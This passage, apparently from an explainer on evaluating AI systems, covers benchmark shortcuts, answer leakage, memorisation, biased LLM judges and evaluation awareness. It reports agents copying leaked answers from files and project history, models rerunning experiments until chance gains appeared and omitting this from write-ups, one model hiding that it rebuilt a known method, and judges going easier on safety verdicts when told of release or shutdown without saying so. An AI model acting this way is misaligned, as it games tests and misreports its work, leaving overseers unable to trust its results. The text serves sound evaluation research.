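Here *P*ₒ is the share of questions the program got right and *P*ₑ is the share that guessing would get right. A kappa of 0 means the program did no better than guessing, and 1 means it got every question right. The program scored above 0.2, the researchers' threshold for a small but detectable effect, on nine of the 19 benchmarks. With two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.2 means getting 60% of questions right when guessing would get 50%.

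Word counts predicted the answers much better on two benchmarks. Kappa was above 0.6 on Corporate Lobbying, a legal test with two possible answers, and on SpaceNLI, a spatial reasoning test with three. If the possible answers were equally common, counting words would get at least 80% right on the first and 73% on the second. Language models' scores covered a similar range whether or not word counts predicted the answers, so these benchmarks were not simply the easy ones.

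### Whether the models used the cue

The program had been trained on questions from each benchmark along with their answers. Language models usually haven't been, so they may not be able to use a pattern that the program can learn. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore took the benchmarks on which the program had done well and compared language models' accuracy on the questions the program got right with their accuracy on the ones it got wrong.

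Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the questions that the program could predict. This is moderate evidence that they used the same cues, but those questions may also have been easier for anyone who could do the task. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that the questions were easier, because only some companies' models showed the pattern. Their argument is weaker because they tested 18 models from OpenAI but only two from several other companies, and those on just five benchmarks. All the models are now several generations old.

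A better test changes the cue but keeps the task the same. Niven and Kao did this in 2019 with a benchmark on which BERT, an older language model, had learned to look for the word "not". They rewrote questions so that the telltale words no longer indicated the right answer, and BERT's accuracy collapsed.

Some later examples are much less subtle. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, looked at SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which a model must fix real software bugs. In several tasks, the bug report gave the correct fix word for word and named the files to change. A programmer may well get a report like that at work, so the test is arguably fair, but a model that follows the report has shown little ability to find a bug.

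Mohl and colleagues also found tasks with very few plausible answers. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers, and some of its questions require only the colour of a line or a statistical significance value. Models could guess "<0.05" because so many papers report it. The chance of guessing such an answer correctly is far higher than it appears, much as it was for Clever Hans when the answer was 3, his favourite number.

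A model can sometimes score well without reading the question, because one answer is correct most of the time. In *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026), a model has to decide whether a known security flaw in borrowed code really affects a program that uses it. The flaw has no effect in 53 of the 75 cases, so a system that always answered "not affected" would be right 71% of the time. Two of the nine models tested, MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged 71% and 73%. Both identified some of the affected programs, so they weren't just giving the same answer every time, but their accuracy alone wouldn't have shown this. *VEX-BENCH* also asks why a program is unaffected and uses measures that don't reward a constant answer.

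### Files within the agent's reach

An AI agent is a model that uses tools over many steps, for instance to open files, run programs and search the web. It could therefore come across a test's answer in many more places. A transcript of the agent's actions may show whether it did, but a single transcript can be far too long for a person to read comfortably.

Mohl and colleagues tested whether other models could do some of the reading. They collected transcripts from benchmarks in programming (SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and KernelBench), research (CORE-Bench, MLE-Bench and MLRC-Bench), customer service (Tau2) and computer security (CVE-Bench). Two AI scanners graded the transcripts for signs that the agent had access to the answer. Human reviewers used the same scale to grade a first batch of transcripts and a sample from a second:

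| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence of leakage |
| 1 | Possible leakage, but the evidence is inconclusive |
| 2 | Clear leakage that does not appear to affect the validity of the test |
| 3 | Clear leakage that affects whether agents pass |

In the first batch, people gave 32 of 298 transcripts (11%) a grade of 2 or 3, and another 31 a grade of 1. Every transcript from the easier version of CORE-Bench showed at least possible leakage, while the other benchmarks in that batch had very few cases, so the 11% rate isn't typical of benchmarks.

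In one CORE-Bench task, an agent had to run three programs in order and report the labels on two lines in the resulting graph. The labels were also written in the third program, which draws the graph. The agent opened that file and copied the labels without running the programs. Its answer was correct, but it had not reproduced anything. In a SWE-bench Verified task, an agent found the developers' later fix in the project's stored history and copied it, including the comments.

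The scanners missed many of these cases. In the first batch, GPT-5.4 caught 17 of the 32 clear ones and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 15. Together they caught 20 but raised 28 false alarms. One scanner mistook ordinary customer-service conversations for leaks because the customer mentioned details of an order. The human grades are also imperfect, since the reviewers often disagreed at first about what counted, and in the second batch they could see the scanners' verdicts before giving their own.

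A transcript that shows no sign of copying is also weak evidence that the agent had no access to the answer. When Mohl and colleagues deliberately gave agents the solutions, the transcripts rarely made this clear. Agents often did the work themselves, and some failed even with the answer available. A leak can therefore distort rankings as well as inflate scores, because an agent that copies the answer will beat an equally able one that doesn't. Evaluators need to search the files as well as read the transcripts.

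How many transcripts to read depends on how good the readers are. Suppose leakage shows in a share *p* of transcripts, and a reader notices it with probability *s*. The chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen transcripts is

(1 − *ps*)^*n*

If 5% of transcripts show leakage and the reader never misses it, the chance of finding none in 59 transcripts is just under 5%. If the reader misses half the cases, it takes 119 transcripts to bring that chance below 5%. Even then, an evaluator can rule out only leakage rates of 5% or more, so a benchmark with a few leaked answers could still pass.

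Other audits in 2026, including *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), found answers that agents could access in several well-known benchmarks besides CORE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

### Moving the answer key out of reach

Telling an agent not to look at the answers is a weak control because it works only if the agent obeys. It is safer to keep the answer key and the scoring on a system the agent can't reach, much as Fred Helfers kept the layout of his drug-dog tests outside the search area.

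This is harder with software, because the evaluator usually has to run the agent's code to find out whether it works. If the correct outputs are stored where the code runs, the code can get at them. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, deal with this by separating running from marking. Their system, SplitBench, works as follows:

1. The agent works in its own environment, which doesn't contain the expected answers.
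2. When it finishes, SplitBench copies its work into a fresh environment.
3. A trusted grader elsewhere sends in the input for a test, such as the text "abcdef" with an instruction to take every second letter.
4. The agent's code runs and sends back its output.
5. The grader compares the output with the expected answer, "ace", and decides the score. The expected answer never enters the environment where the code ran.

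Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in two existing benchmarks to this system, at a median cost of about $10 per task. The system graded 98.7% of agents' attempts the same way as the original graders, so the extra protection hardly changes the scoring of ordinary work. The other 22 tasks did not convert, and a benchmark's owner may have to drop or redesign such tasks to use the system.

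Hiding the answers from the agent can't fix a weak test. If a task checks only one input, code that handles only that input will pass. Hiding the answers also wouldn't help when a bug report spells out its own fix, since the agent has to read the report.

Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, also recommend keeping agents away from the answers, and suggest a way to detect when this fails. Evaluators would plant random values, called canaries, in places an agent has no legitimate reason to read. If a canary appears in the agent's output, the agent has read something it shouldn't have, and its score is unreliable. But an agent could read the answer without repeating the canary beside it, so output without a canary is only weak evidence that the agent didn't see the answer.

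VEX-BENCH combines several of these protections. Shi and colleagues kept the labels outside the agent's environment and removed the project's history, which might have contained later fixes. They let agents search the web because security analysts do. This was reasonable because the answers were not online. Five annotators with software and security experience had worked them out from scratch, spending about half an hour on each case.

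### Answers learned before the test

A model may recall an answer from its training data even if the evaluator hides the answer key and blocks web access. Language models train on huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, which may include a benchmark's questions, its answers or discussions of both. In a borderline case from CVE-Bench, an agent used a program's secret key without looking for it, apparently because it remembered the key from public material. Both scanners and the human reviewer gave this a grade of 1, since it could be seen as either a clear violation or a fair use of public information.

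Blind tests of dogs and facilitators don't have this problem in the same form, because testers can roll the dice again or pick a new picture. A benchmark usually stays the same for years. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites leakage into training data as well as flawed tests, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. Mohl and colleagues list SWE-bench Pro among the benchmarks since found to have flaws.

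Evaluators can keep their tasks private, write new ones, or use tasks based on events after the model's training data ends. Private tasks can stay usable the longest, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. They also stop being fully private once the evaluator sends them to a company's model, unless the company can be trusted not to keep them. New tasks, like the unpublished problems in FirstProof, are safe until somebody publishes the solutions. VEX-BENCH's code and data are now online, so future models may have seen its answers.

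Researchers can also use later-dated tasks to measure the effect of memory. If a model does well on tasks from before its training data ends and badly on later ones, it may have memorised the earlier tasks, or the later ones may be harder. Testing several models with different end dates can distinguish these explanations. Memory is the likely reason if each model's score drops at its own end date, but if all the scores drop in the same month, the tasks probably got harder.

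Using new tasks makes scores hard to compare from one year to the next. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed set for comparison over time and adding a regularly updated one. They also suspect that models can learn a benchmark's format and do better on new tasks in the same style. If so, scores could somewhat overstate ability even on tasks that no model has seen.

### Two models that had not seen the paper and two that had

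*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, shows how quickly a new task can expire. It tested whether AI could make a discovery in machine learning without help. Owen and Bye chose a recent paper by human researchers on SDPO, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. They then asked models that had never seen the paper to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The models didn't have to rediscover SDPO, and were scored on how much of SDPO's improvement they could match.

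The first two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after allowing for that. Sol seems to have achieved even this by copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got better numbers by chance, and neither made this clear in its write-up.

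While Epoch AI was finishing the study, newer models came out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It left the method out of its account of the work, but it had searched the files it was given for the name "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but stopped after several disappointing experiments.

Owen and Bye attribute most of Astra's score to memory, although by score alone it would seem the best inventor of the four models. It is hard to say how much of its lead over Sol came from memory and how much from greater ability, because Astra was both newer and better informed. Owen and Bye avoided this problem by also testing a single model, Fable 5, with and without the text of the paper, which contained the answer.

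None of the models that had the paper in memory or were given it matched its full result. Leakage makes a success hard to interpret, but it can make a failure more informative. These models did not need to come up with the idea, so carrying it out must also have been difficult. The evidence covers only one discovery and a handful of models, and another paper might have been easier to rediscover or implement.

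### Testing for memory

Owen and Bye could recognise SDPO in Astra's work because they knew the paper well. A post on the forum LessWrong, *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, describes a quicker way to check whether a model knows a paper. The model is given the title and asked for the authors, and the correct surnames are counted over four attempts. None of seven models could name any of the six authors for *Alignment Pretraining*, but three of them named four of the five authors for *Conditional Misalignment*.

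That suggests the three models were trained on the second paper but doesn't prove it, because many of its authors had also written a well-known paper on a similar subject in February 2025, which could have been in all the models' training data. A model could therefore infer the names from the title, so the wording of the test question can give away the answer. The test can also miss a paper if the model can reproduce its method but not its authors' names. A better check would be to ask for a detail that appears only in the paper, such as an unusual number in its results.

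### An order for checking a score

The cheapest checks come first, since some of them can rule out a benchmark before anyone pays to run it:

1. Remove the information that each task depends on and score a system on what is left. Also work out what a constant answer or a few common guesses would get. If either beats the supposed chance level, rewrite the tasks or raise the chance level.
2. Search every file and website the agent will be able to open for the answers. Move the answer key and the scoring to a system it can't reach.
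3. Compare the date each answer became public with the date the model's training data ends. If the answer came first, use a newer task, or ask the model for details that it could know only from having seen the solution.
4. Run the test and read at least 60 randomly chosen transcripts, or 120 if the readers are likely to miss half the leaks.
5. Remove every task with a leaked answer, rescore all the models on the rest, and publish both sets of scores.

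## What a grader should not know

In a blind test of a detection dog, nobody near the dog knows where the target is, but someone who grades an AI system's responses usually has to know the right answer. That knowledge can't change a response that is already written, but the grader can still misread it, just as a handler who expects drugs may mistake a turn of the dog's head for an alert.

A grader is the person, program or model that scores a response. Researchers call a language model that does this job an LLM judge. Any grader needs the question, the response and a standard to mark it against. The grader doesn't need to know who produced the response, which version of an experiment it came from, its previous score, or which result the evaluator hopes for. Knowing any of these can change the score even when the response stays the same.

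### An answer key for the grader

Without an answer key, an LLM judge has to rely on its own answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes judges that answered each question themselves and then marked other models' responses against that answer. They got better at spotting mistakes when their own answer was right, but could mark correct responses down when it was wrong.

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the scores five LLM judges gave with and without a reference answer that deserved full marks. On two benchmarks, the reference changed between 35% and 49% of the scores. The new scores generally agreed better with those of human graders, so the judges seem to have needed the reference.

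The mark attached to a reference answer can be a cue. When the reference carried a mark from 1 to 4 out of 5, three of the five judges tended to give responses similar marks. The reference's wording can be a cue too. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges may prefer a response that repeats the reference word for word over equally good ones. A list of the facts a response must contain would give a judge less wording to match.

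A judge may also ignore the answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to mark responses against them. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy in following the key fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. The judges typically erred by rejecting responses that matched the altered key. Accuracy hardly changed when the altered key agreed with the judge's own answer.

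A judge that overrules the answer key will give wrong marks on questions where its own knowledge is out of date or mistaken, which are the questions where the key matters most. The same habit can look sensible when the key is wrong. An evaluator can check for it by slipping a few altered keys into a trial run.

### Ten models judge their own choices

Many researchers have reported that LLM judges favour their own work. This is hard to establish, because a model that gives its own responses high scores may have written better ones. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of recognisable writing by using only prewritten sentences. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences. Every model then scored all 300 selections for qualities such as originality and coherence,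 without being told which model had made them.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, with 4.88 out of 7 for its own and 3.79 for the others, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything one of two neighbouring scores. After these changes, the average preference for a judge's own selections was effectively zero (0.003 points).

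With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points. A different analysis of all ten, which let the preference vary by judge, found no significant average effect but large differences between judges. So the result is good evidence against a general tendency, but it doesn't rule out a preference in any particular judge.

In a second experiment, the researchers made 40 pairs for each judge. Each pair matched one of the judge's own selections with one by another model that the judge had scored about equally when blind. The judge scored each selection again under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". These are the average scores:

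| Who really made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, while the true source made almost no difference. Six judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered scores, and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them.

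Few evaluators would give a judge such a blunt label, but a system that asks a model to review and improve its own draft may reveal who wrote it.

### Scoring the same responses under two labels

An evaluator can measure the effect of a label on any grader. Take 100 responses, 50 from Model A and 50 from Model B. The grader scores each one out of 10 twice, once labelled "Model A" and once labelled "Model B". If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two scores for response *i*, the label effect is the mean difference:

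*L* = (1/100) × Σ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

Suppose the responses average 7.2 under the first label and 6.8 under the second, so *L* is 0.4. Each response is compared with itself, so a difference in quality can't explain the gap, but chance still could. If the 100 differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 1.5/√100 = 0.15, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.7.

Suppose the same grader had earlier scored both models' responses under their true names, and Model A had won by 0.5 points. About 0.4 of that lead may have come from the name, which leaves 0.1 for the responses. This subtraction assumes the label affects both models' scores equally. The evaluator can check this assumption by calculating *L* separately for each model's 50 responses.

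A grader who scores the same response under two model names must not remember the first score when giving the second. An LLM judge can start a new conversation each time. With people, it is easier to use two groups, one told that the response is Model A's and the other that it is Model B's. A third round with no label would show whether one name raises scores or the other lowers them.

An average effect can be small because larger effects cancel out. When Chae and colleagues repeated their label experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty by 0.24 points out of 10 but lowered scores for feasibility by 0.12. The effect should therefore be calculated for each criterion as well as for the total.

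Real product names also have reputations. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found the strongest shifts when three judges saw text under false names, and text labelled "Claude" did especially well. A judge that favours its own name may just be responding to that name's good reputation, which is why Chae and colleagues named no models.

### People who know the source

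Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, gave people and AI models the same task. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one dull incident on a bus in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. The graders chose the version that better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw true ones, and some saw the labels swapped. The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's version:

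| Graders | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. People slightly preferred GPT-4's versions when they didn't know the source, but had no such preference when the labels were correct.

The labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so a famous author's prestige may explain part of the effect. Neutral labels gave similar results, but the researchers tested them only on the models. The experiment also compared a human author with an AI, so it doesn't show how much people favour one AI company's product over another's.

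*Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of human or AI labels on readers' ratings of short stories. The average rating was 4.72 for stories labelled human, 4.52 for those labelled AI and 4.37 for those with neither label. With only about 250 readers in three groups, the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.4 points. Its readers also rated stories, while those in the Queneau experiment had to choose between two versions, and having to choose probably made the labels harder to ignore.

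Knowing what an experiment is for can still bias a grader when the labels are hidden. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tests a way of making text sound less like AI. To check an LLM judge's scores, a single grader, one of the paper's authors, marked 60 pairs of responses with the labels hidden and the order balanced. An outsider would have been a better choice, because the author had reason to want the method to succeed and knew what kind of writing it was supposed to produce.

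### Earlier scores and later consequences

When a model revises a rejected response, the software may pass the old score to the judge along with the new draft. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts out of 5, where 4 was a pass. In one condition, they were given only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In another, they were also given an attempt number, an earlier score and a note that the text was a revision. The researchers drew the earlier score at random from below the pass mark, so it held no information about the text.

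In 192,000 attempted evaluations, seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with the note than without it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points. The eighth judge, Llama-3.1-8B, showed almost no change.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the note contained other details too. In a closer look at GPT-4.1 on one story, it made little difference whether the earlier score was 1 or 3.9. No one tested high earlier scores, so it is unclear whether they would have raised the new scores.

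Kapetanovic and colleagues also used real data from a system that checks marketing messages for prohibited content. On 222 messages that an older program had classified wrongly, GPT-4.1 gave the right verdict 21.6% of the time when it did not see the program's verdict and 11.3% when it did. The researchers also deliberately attached wrong verdicts to other messages. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly on its own, and it switched to the wrong verdict on 17 of them.

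Warning the judge to ignore the note removed the average loss of accuracy on the marketing messages with planted verdicts, but it did not reduce the fall in scores on a summary. Asking the judge to reason step by step made that fall larger. Leaving the old score out is simpler and more reliable than adding a warning.

Unlike these random scores, an earlier score from a careful grader is informative, and a second grader who sees it may well be more accurate. But their agreement is then only weak evidence that the first grader was right.

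Telling a judge the consequences of its scores can also change those scores. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges decide whether 1,520 fixed responses were safe. They sometimes told the judges that low scores would lead to the model's retraining or shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The largest shift came from DeepSeek-R1 on subtly harmful responses. It called 33.1% of them unsafe when told of no consequences and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release.

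In 58 of the 72 comparisons, verdicts became more lenient or did not change. That count makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because it includes ties and many of the comparisons share the same responses. Still, the judge did not need the sentence, so an evaluator can leave it out.

### Reasons that don't mention the label

It would be easier to catch these effects if judges admitted to them. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six LLM judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. Each response carried an invented label about its source, its date or its author. The researchers then swapped the two labels in each pair and measured how much more often the favoured label won. They also checked whether the judge's stated reason mentioned it. The table shows some of the largest shifts, and one label that had almost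 no effect:

| Judge and material | Labels | Shift in choices (percentage points) | Reasons mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B, stories | Human or AI | 45 | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o, factual answers | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Black or white author | 3 | 46% |

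The written reasons are therefore a poor guide to what influenced a judge. Claude 3 Haiku followed the date without mentioning it, much as facilitators guided the typing without realizing it. Qwen often mentioned ethnicity but hardly acted on it. Labels for the author's gender had little effect on any judge.

The judges had to name the winner before giving a brief reason, so the reason was a justification for a choice already made. A date can be relevant when judging an explanation, since one from 2025 is more likely to be up to date than one from 1950, but not when judging a short story. All six judges are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But in the study by Gupta and colleagues, reasoning written before the verdict didn't reveal the influence either. A keyword search of 4,560 pieces of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning found no mention of what would happen to the model.

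Researchers with access to a judge's internal workings may be able to do better. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added cues such as "GPT-2:" before an answer, or a note that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful, and found that these shifted the judge's internal activity in consistent directions. A simple measure of that shift helped to predict which answers would lose marks, even on new kinds of question. Given one answer that lost marks and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a method that used only the text. Outsiders who can reach a model only through a company's website can't do this, so they have to change the label and see whether the score changes.

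### A procedure for masked grading

Masking means removing anything that would tell the grader where a response came from. It works best when someone who won't be grading does it:

1. **Replace names with codes.** Give every response a random code, and keep the list that links codes to systems away from the graders and from any agent that could reach the scoring system. Delete model names, dates, earlier scores and notes about the experiment.
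2. **Make the formatting uniform.** Use the same headings, bullet points and spacing throughout, and cut stock openings and sign-offs that are typical of one system. Have a second person check that the content is unchanged.
3. **Randomise the order.** If graders compare responses in pairs, show each pair both ways round.
4. **Separate the sessions.** Start a new conversation for every response an LLM judge scores. Give people breaks, and don't let them see one another's scores.
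5. **Include responses of known quality.** Mix in some that independent experts have already agreed are good or bad.
6. **Fix the scores before revealing the sources.** Save a dated copy first. If someone later finds a real marking error, publish the original score next to the corrected one.

The order in which a grader sees two answers can affect its choice. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), by Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, GPT-4o chose the first of two stories 78% of the time when the first was labelled as written by a human and the second as written by an AI. With the labels reversed, it still chose the first story 62% of the time. Either the first stories were better or GPT-4o favoured whatever came first, and only reversing the order of the stories could show which.

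The responses of known quality show whether a grader can do the job at all. Gupta and colleagues included some that were openly harmful, and DeepSeek-R1 failed to flag about a quarter of those from one benchmark, even when nobody mentioned consequences. The evaluator should decide in advance how poor a grader must be to be excluded. Otherwise the evaluator may be tempted to exclude graders who gave unwelcome scores, and this can change the result. In the study by Chae and colleagues, leaving out just two judges removed the apparent self-preference.

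### When the style gives the source away

A grader may recognise a system by the words it often uses, its tone or the way it organises an argument. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that replacing two words with synonyms made LLM judges less likely to recognise their own responses, and less likely to prefer those responses when the responses were wrong.

People vary a great deal in how well they recognise AI text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies on whether people can recognise AI-generated material, includes many blind tests in which readers couldn't tell AI text from human text. In one, university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. But in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), experts were right 87.6% of the time over about 9,000 examples. The graders who are best at judging quality may therefore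 also be the hardest to keep blind.

Rewriting every response in a neutral style removes only some of the clues to who wrote it. *ECHO* (2026) tested a program that links anonymous peer reviews to submitted papers. The right paper was among its ten best guesses 63.4% of the time, and still 49.7% of the time after an AI had heavily reworded the reviews, compared with 5.3% by chance. The rewording hid much of the style, but the writers could still be identified from the content. In the study by Chae and colleagues, the story selections had no style, yet a simple program identified the model behind them 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

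Rewriting also doesn't work when the test is about writing, because it would erase the quality the graders are supposed to score. In that case, the evaluator can at least avoid LLM judges from the same company as any system in the test, and choose human graders who don't use those systems every day.

After the scores are fixed, the evaluator can ask the graders to guess which system produced each response. With two systems and 100 guesses, random guessing would get 59 or more right only about 4% of the time. Graders may also guess correctly because they expect one system to be better and it is, so they should say what they based their guesses on. If they mostly recognised the style, the evaluator should report that the masking failed and publish the label effect for those graders next to the scores.

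## When the test shows what the evaluator expects

An evaluator can hide the answer key and the models' names from the graders and still get a result that mostly reflects what the evaluator expected to find. The wording or setting of a test may cue the model to the result the evaluator wants, much as a handler's tightened leash can cue a dog. The evaluator's expectations may also affect which prompts they use, which responses they leave out and when they stop testing. These decisions can distort the result even if the test gives the model no cues.

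### Subjects who want to help

In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues in an experiment from which participants can work out what the experimenter hopes to find. These cues can come from the instructions, the equipment or campus gossip. They matter because volunteers try hard to be good subjects. To see how soon people would refuse a pointless task, Orne once handed out about 2,000 sheets of sums and said he would come back eventually. The volunteers were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours.

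Orne also described a "pact of ignorance". A volunteer who has guessed a study's purpose knows that admitting it may spoil the data, and the experimenter, who would then have to throw the data away, has little reason to ask closely.

Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025), in *The Ethics Engine*, compare demand characteristics to the way language models' answers to personality questionnaires shift with the wording. A model may have learned from its training text what usually follows a certain kind of question, so its answers could shift even if it doesn't want to please anyone. Its training data also includes descriptions of the famous experiments and their results, an advantage few of Orne's volunteers had.

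### A famous experiment, with and without its name

In Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, a volunteer had to say which of three lines matched another. Several people secretly working with Asch first gave the same wrong answer, and volunteers went along with them about 37% of the time. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) adapted this and other classic experiments for language models. The model answered after five scripted participants had given a wrong answer. Some prompts described the task as a replication of the Asch experiment, and others described it as a routine group task. Bose also replaced the textbook material with invented material, such as strings of made-up symbols instead of lines.

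The table shows results for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The framing effect is the extra share of answers that choose a safe option when the prompt describes outcomes as gains rather than losses. The sunk-cost effect is the extra share of answers that continue a failing project because of money already spent.

| Effect and material | Experiment not named | Experiment named | People |
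|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity, lines | 0% | 83% | about 37% |
| Conformity, invented symbols | 0% | 39% | |
| Framing, textbook story | 2 points | 62 points | about 50 points |
| Framing, invented stories | 2 points | 79 points | |
| Sunk cost, either material | 0 points | 0 points | about 35 points |

An evaluator who named the Asch experiment would have concluded that this model conforms far more than people do, and one who didn't would have concluded that it never conforms. In some of the cases where it conformed, the model wrote down the right answer and then said it was following the group, so it had not misjudged the lines.

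It is less clear why the name matters. The model may have matched its behaviour to a famous result, or it may have taken the word "conformity" as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests giving the wrong name, such as calling the line task a study of anchoring, but has not yet tried it. Recognising the experiment doesn't seem to be enough on its own. The model never conformed in the unnamed version with lines, although this was still the textbook experiment, which it had probably read about.

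The pattern also doesn't hold in every case. Two Llama models hardly conformed whether or not the prompt named the experiment, and Bose ran the other experiments only on gpt-oss-120B. Naming the experiment made almost no difference in the anchoring experiment, which tests whether an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The model ignored the number when it could already give the real figure, and more or less copied it when the quantity was invented. Bose points out that copying may have been sensible, because the prompt gave no other basis for an estimate.

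### Asking models, and listening for it

Evaluators rarely tell a model that it is in a safety test, but the model may still detect this. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is a cue about the expected result, because recognising a safety test makes it clear which behaviour will pass.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures in two ways whether models recognise that they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. The unprompted measure is how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it might be in a test. A language model scans the transcripts for such remarks, and people check the ones it flags. For the prompted measure, the researchers show a model two transcripts and ask which is more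 likely to come from an evaluation, or ask it after a single conversation whether that was an evaluation.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that reports a model's safety tests, includes these figures from the institute:

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test without being asked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
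| Picks out the test from a pair (chance is 50%) | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Calls a single test conversation an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned testing least often but was the best at recognising it, so someone who only counted remarks would have thought the problem was going away. Remarks can also overstate the problem, because models often mention a possible test and then carry on as if the situation were real. The rates also depend on the tasks and on what the evaluator can read. In the case study, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the institute could not see its reasoning.

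Souly and colleagues also separated clues in the task from clues in the simulated surroundings. When they ran ordinary programming tasks through their simulation, most models did worse than chance at telling the results from real use, and the best was right 62% of the time. The sabotage tests were easier to spot, and the models' explanations often cited the high stakes. That may be unavoidable, because if a model has never had a chance to sabotage safety research in real use, such a chance is good evidence of a test.

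### What EvalDetectBench found

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on a larger collection of 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about each transcript, and its score for that transcript was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

The researchers summarised each model's performance as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three companies' families, the newest model did best.

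Some of these differences could come from the evaluators' own choices. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by as much as 0.08, when the best and worst models were only 0.13 apart. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never called a transcript an evaluation when asked about its likely motivation, but did so over 89% of the time when asked about its origin. The ranking could also change depending on which models' transcripts were included as real conversations, and all the models tended to judge transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. Li and colleagues therefore chose the questions separately for each model and partly corrected for the source of the conversations.

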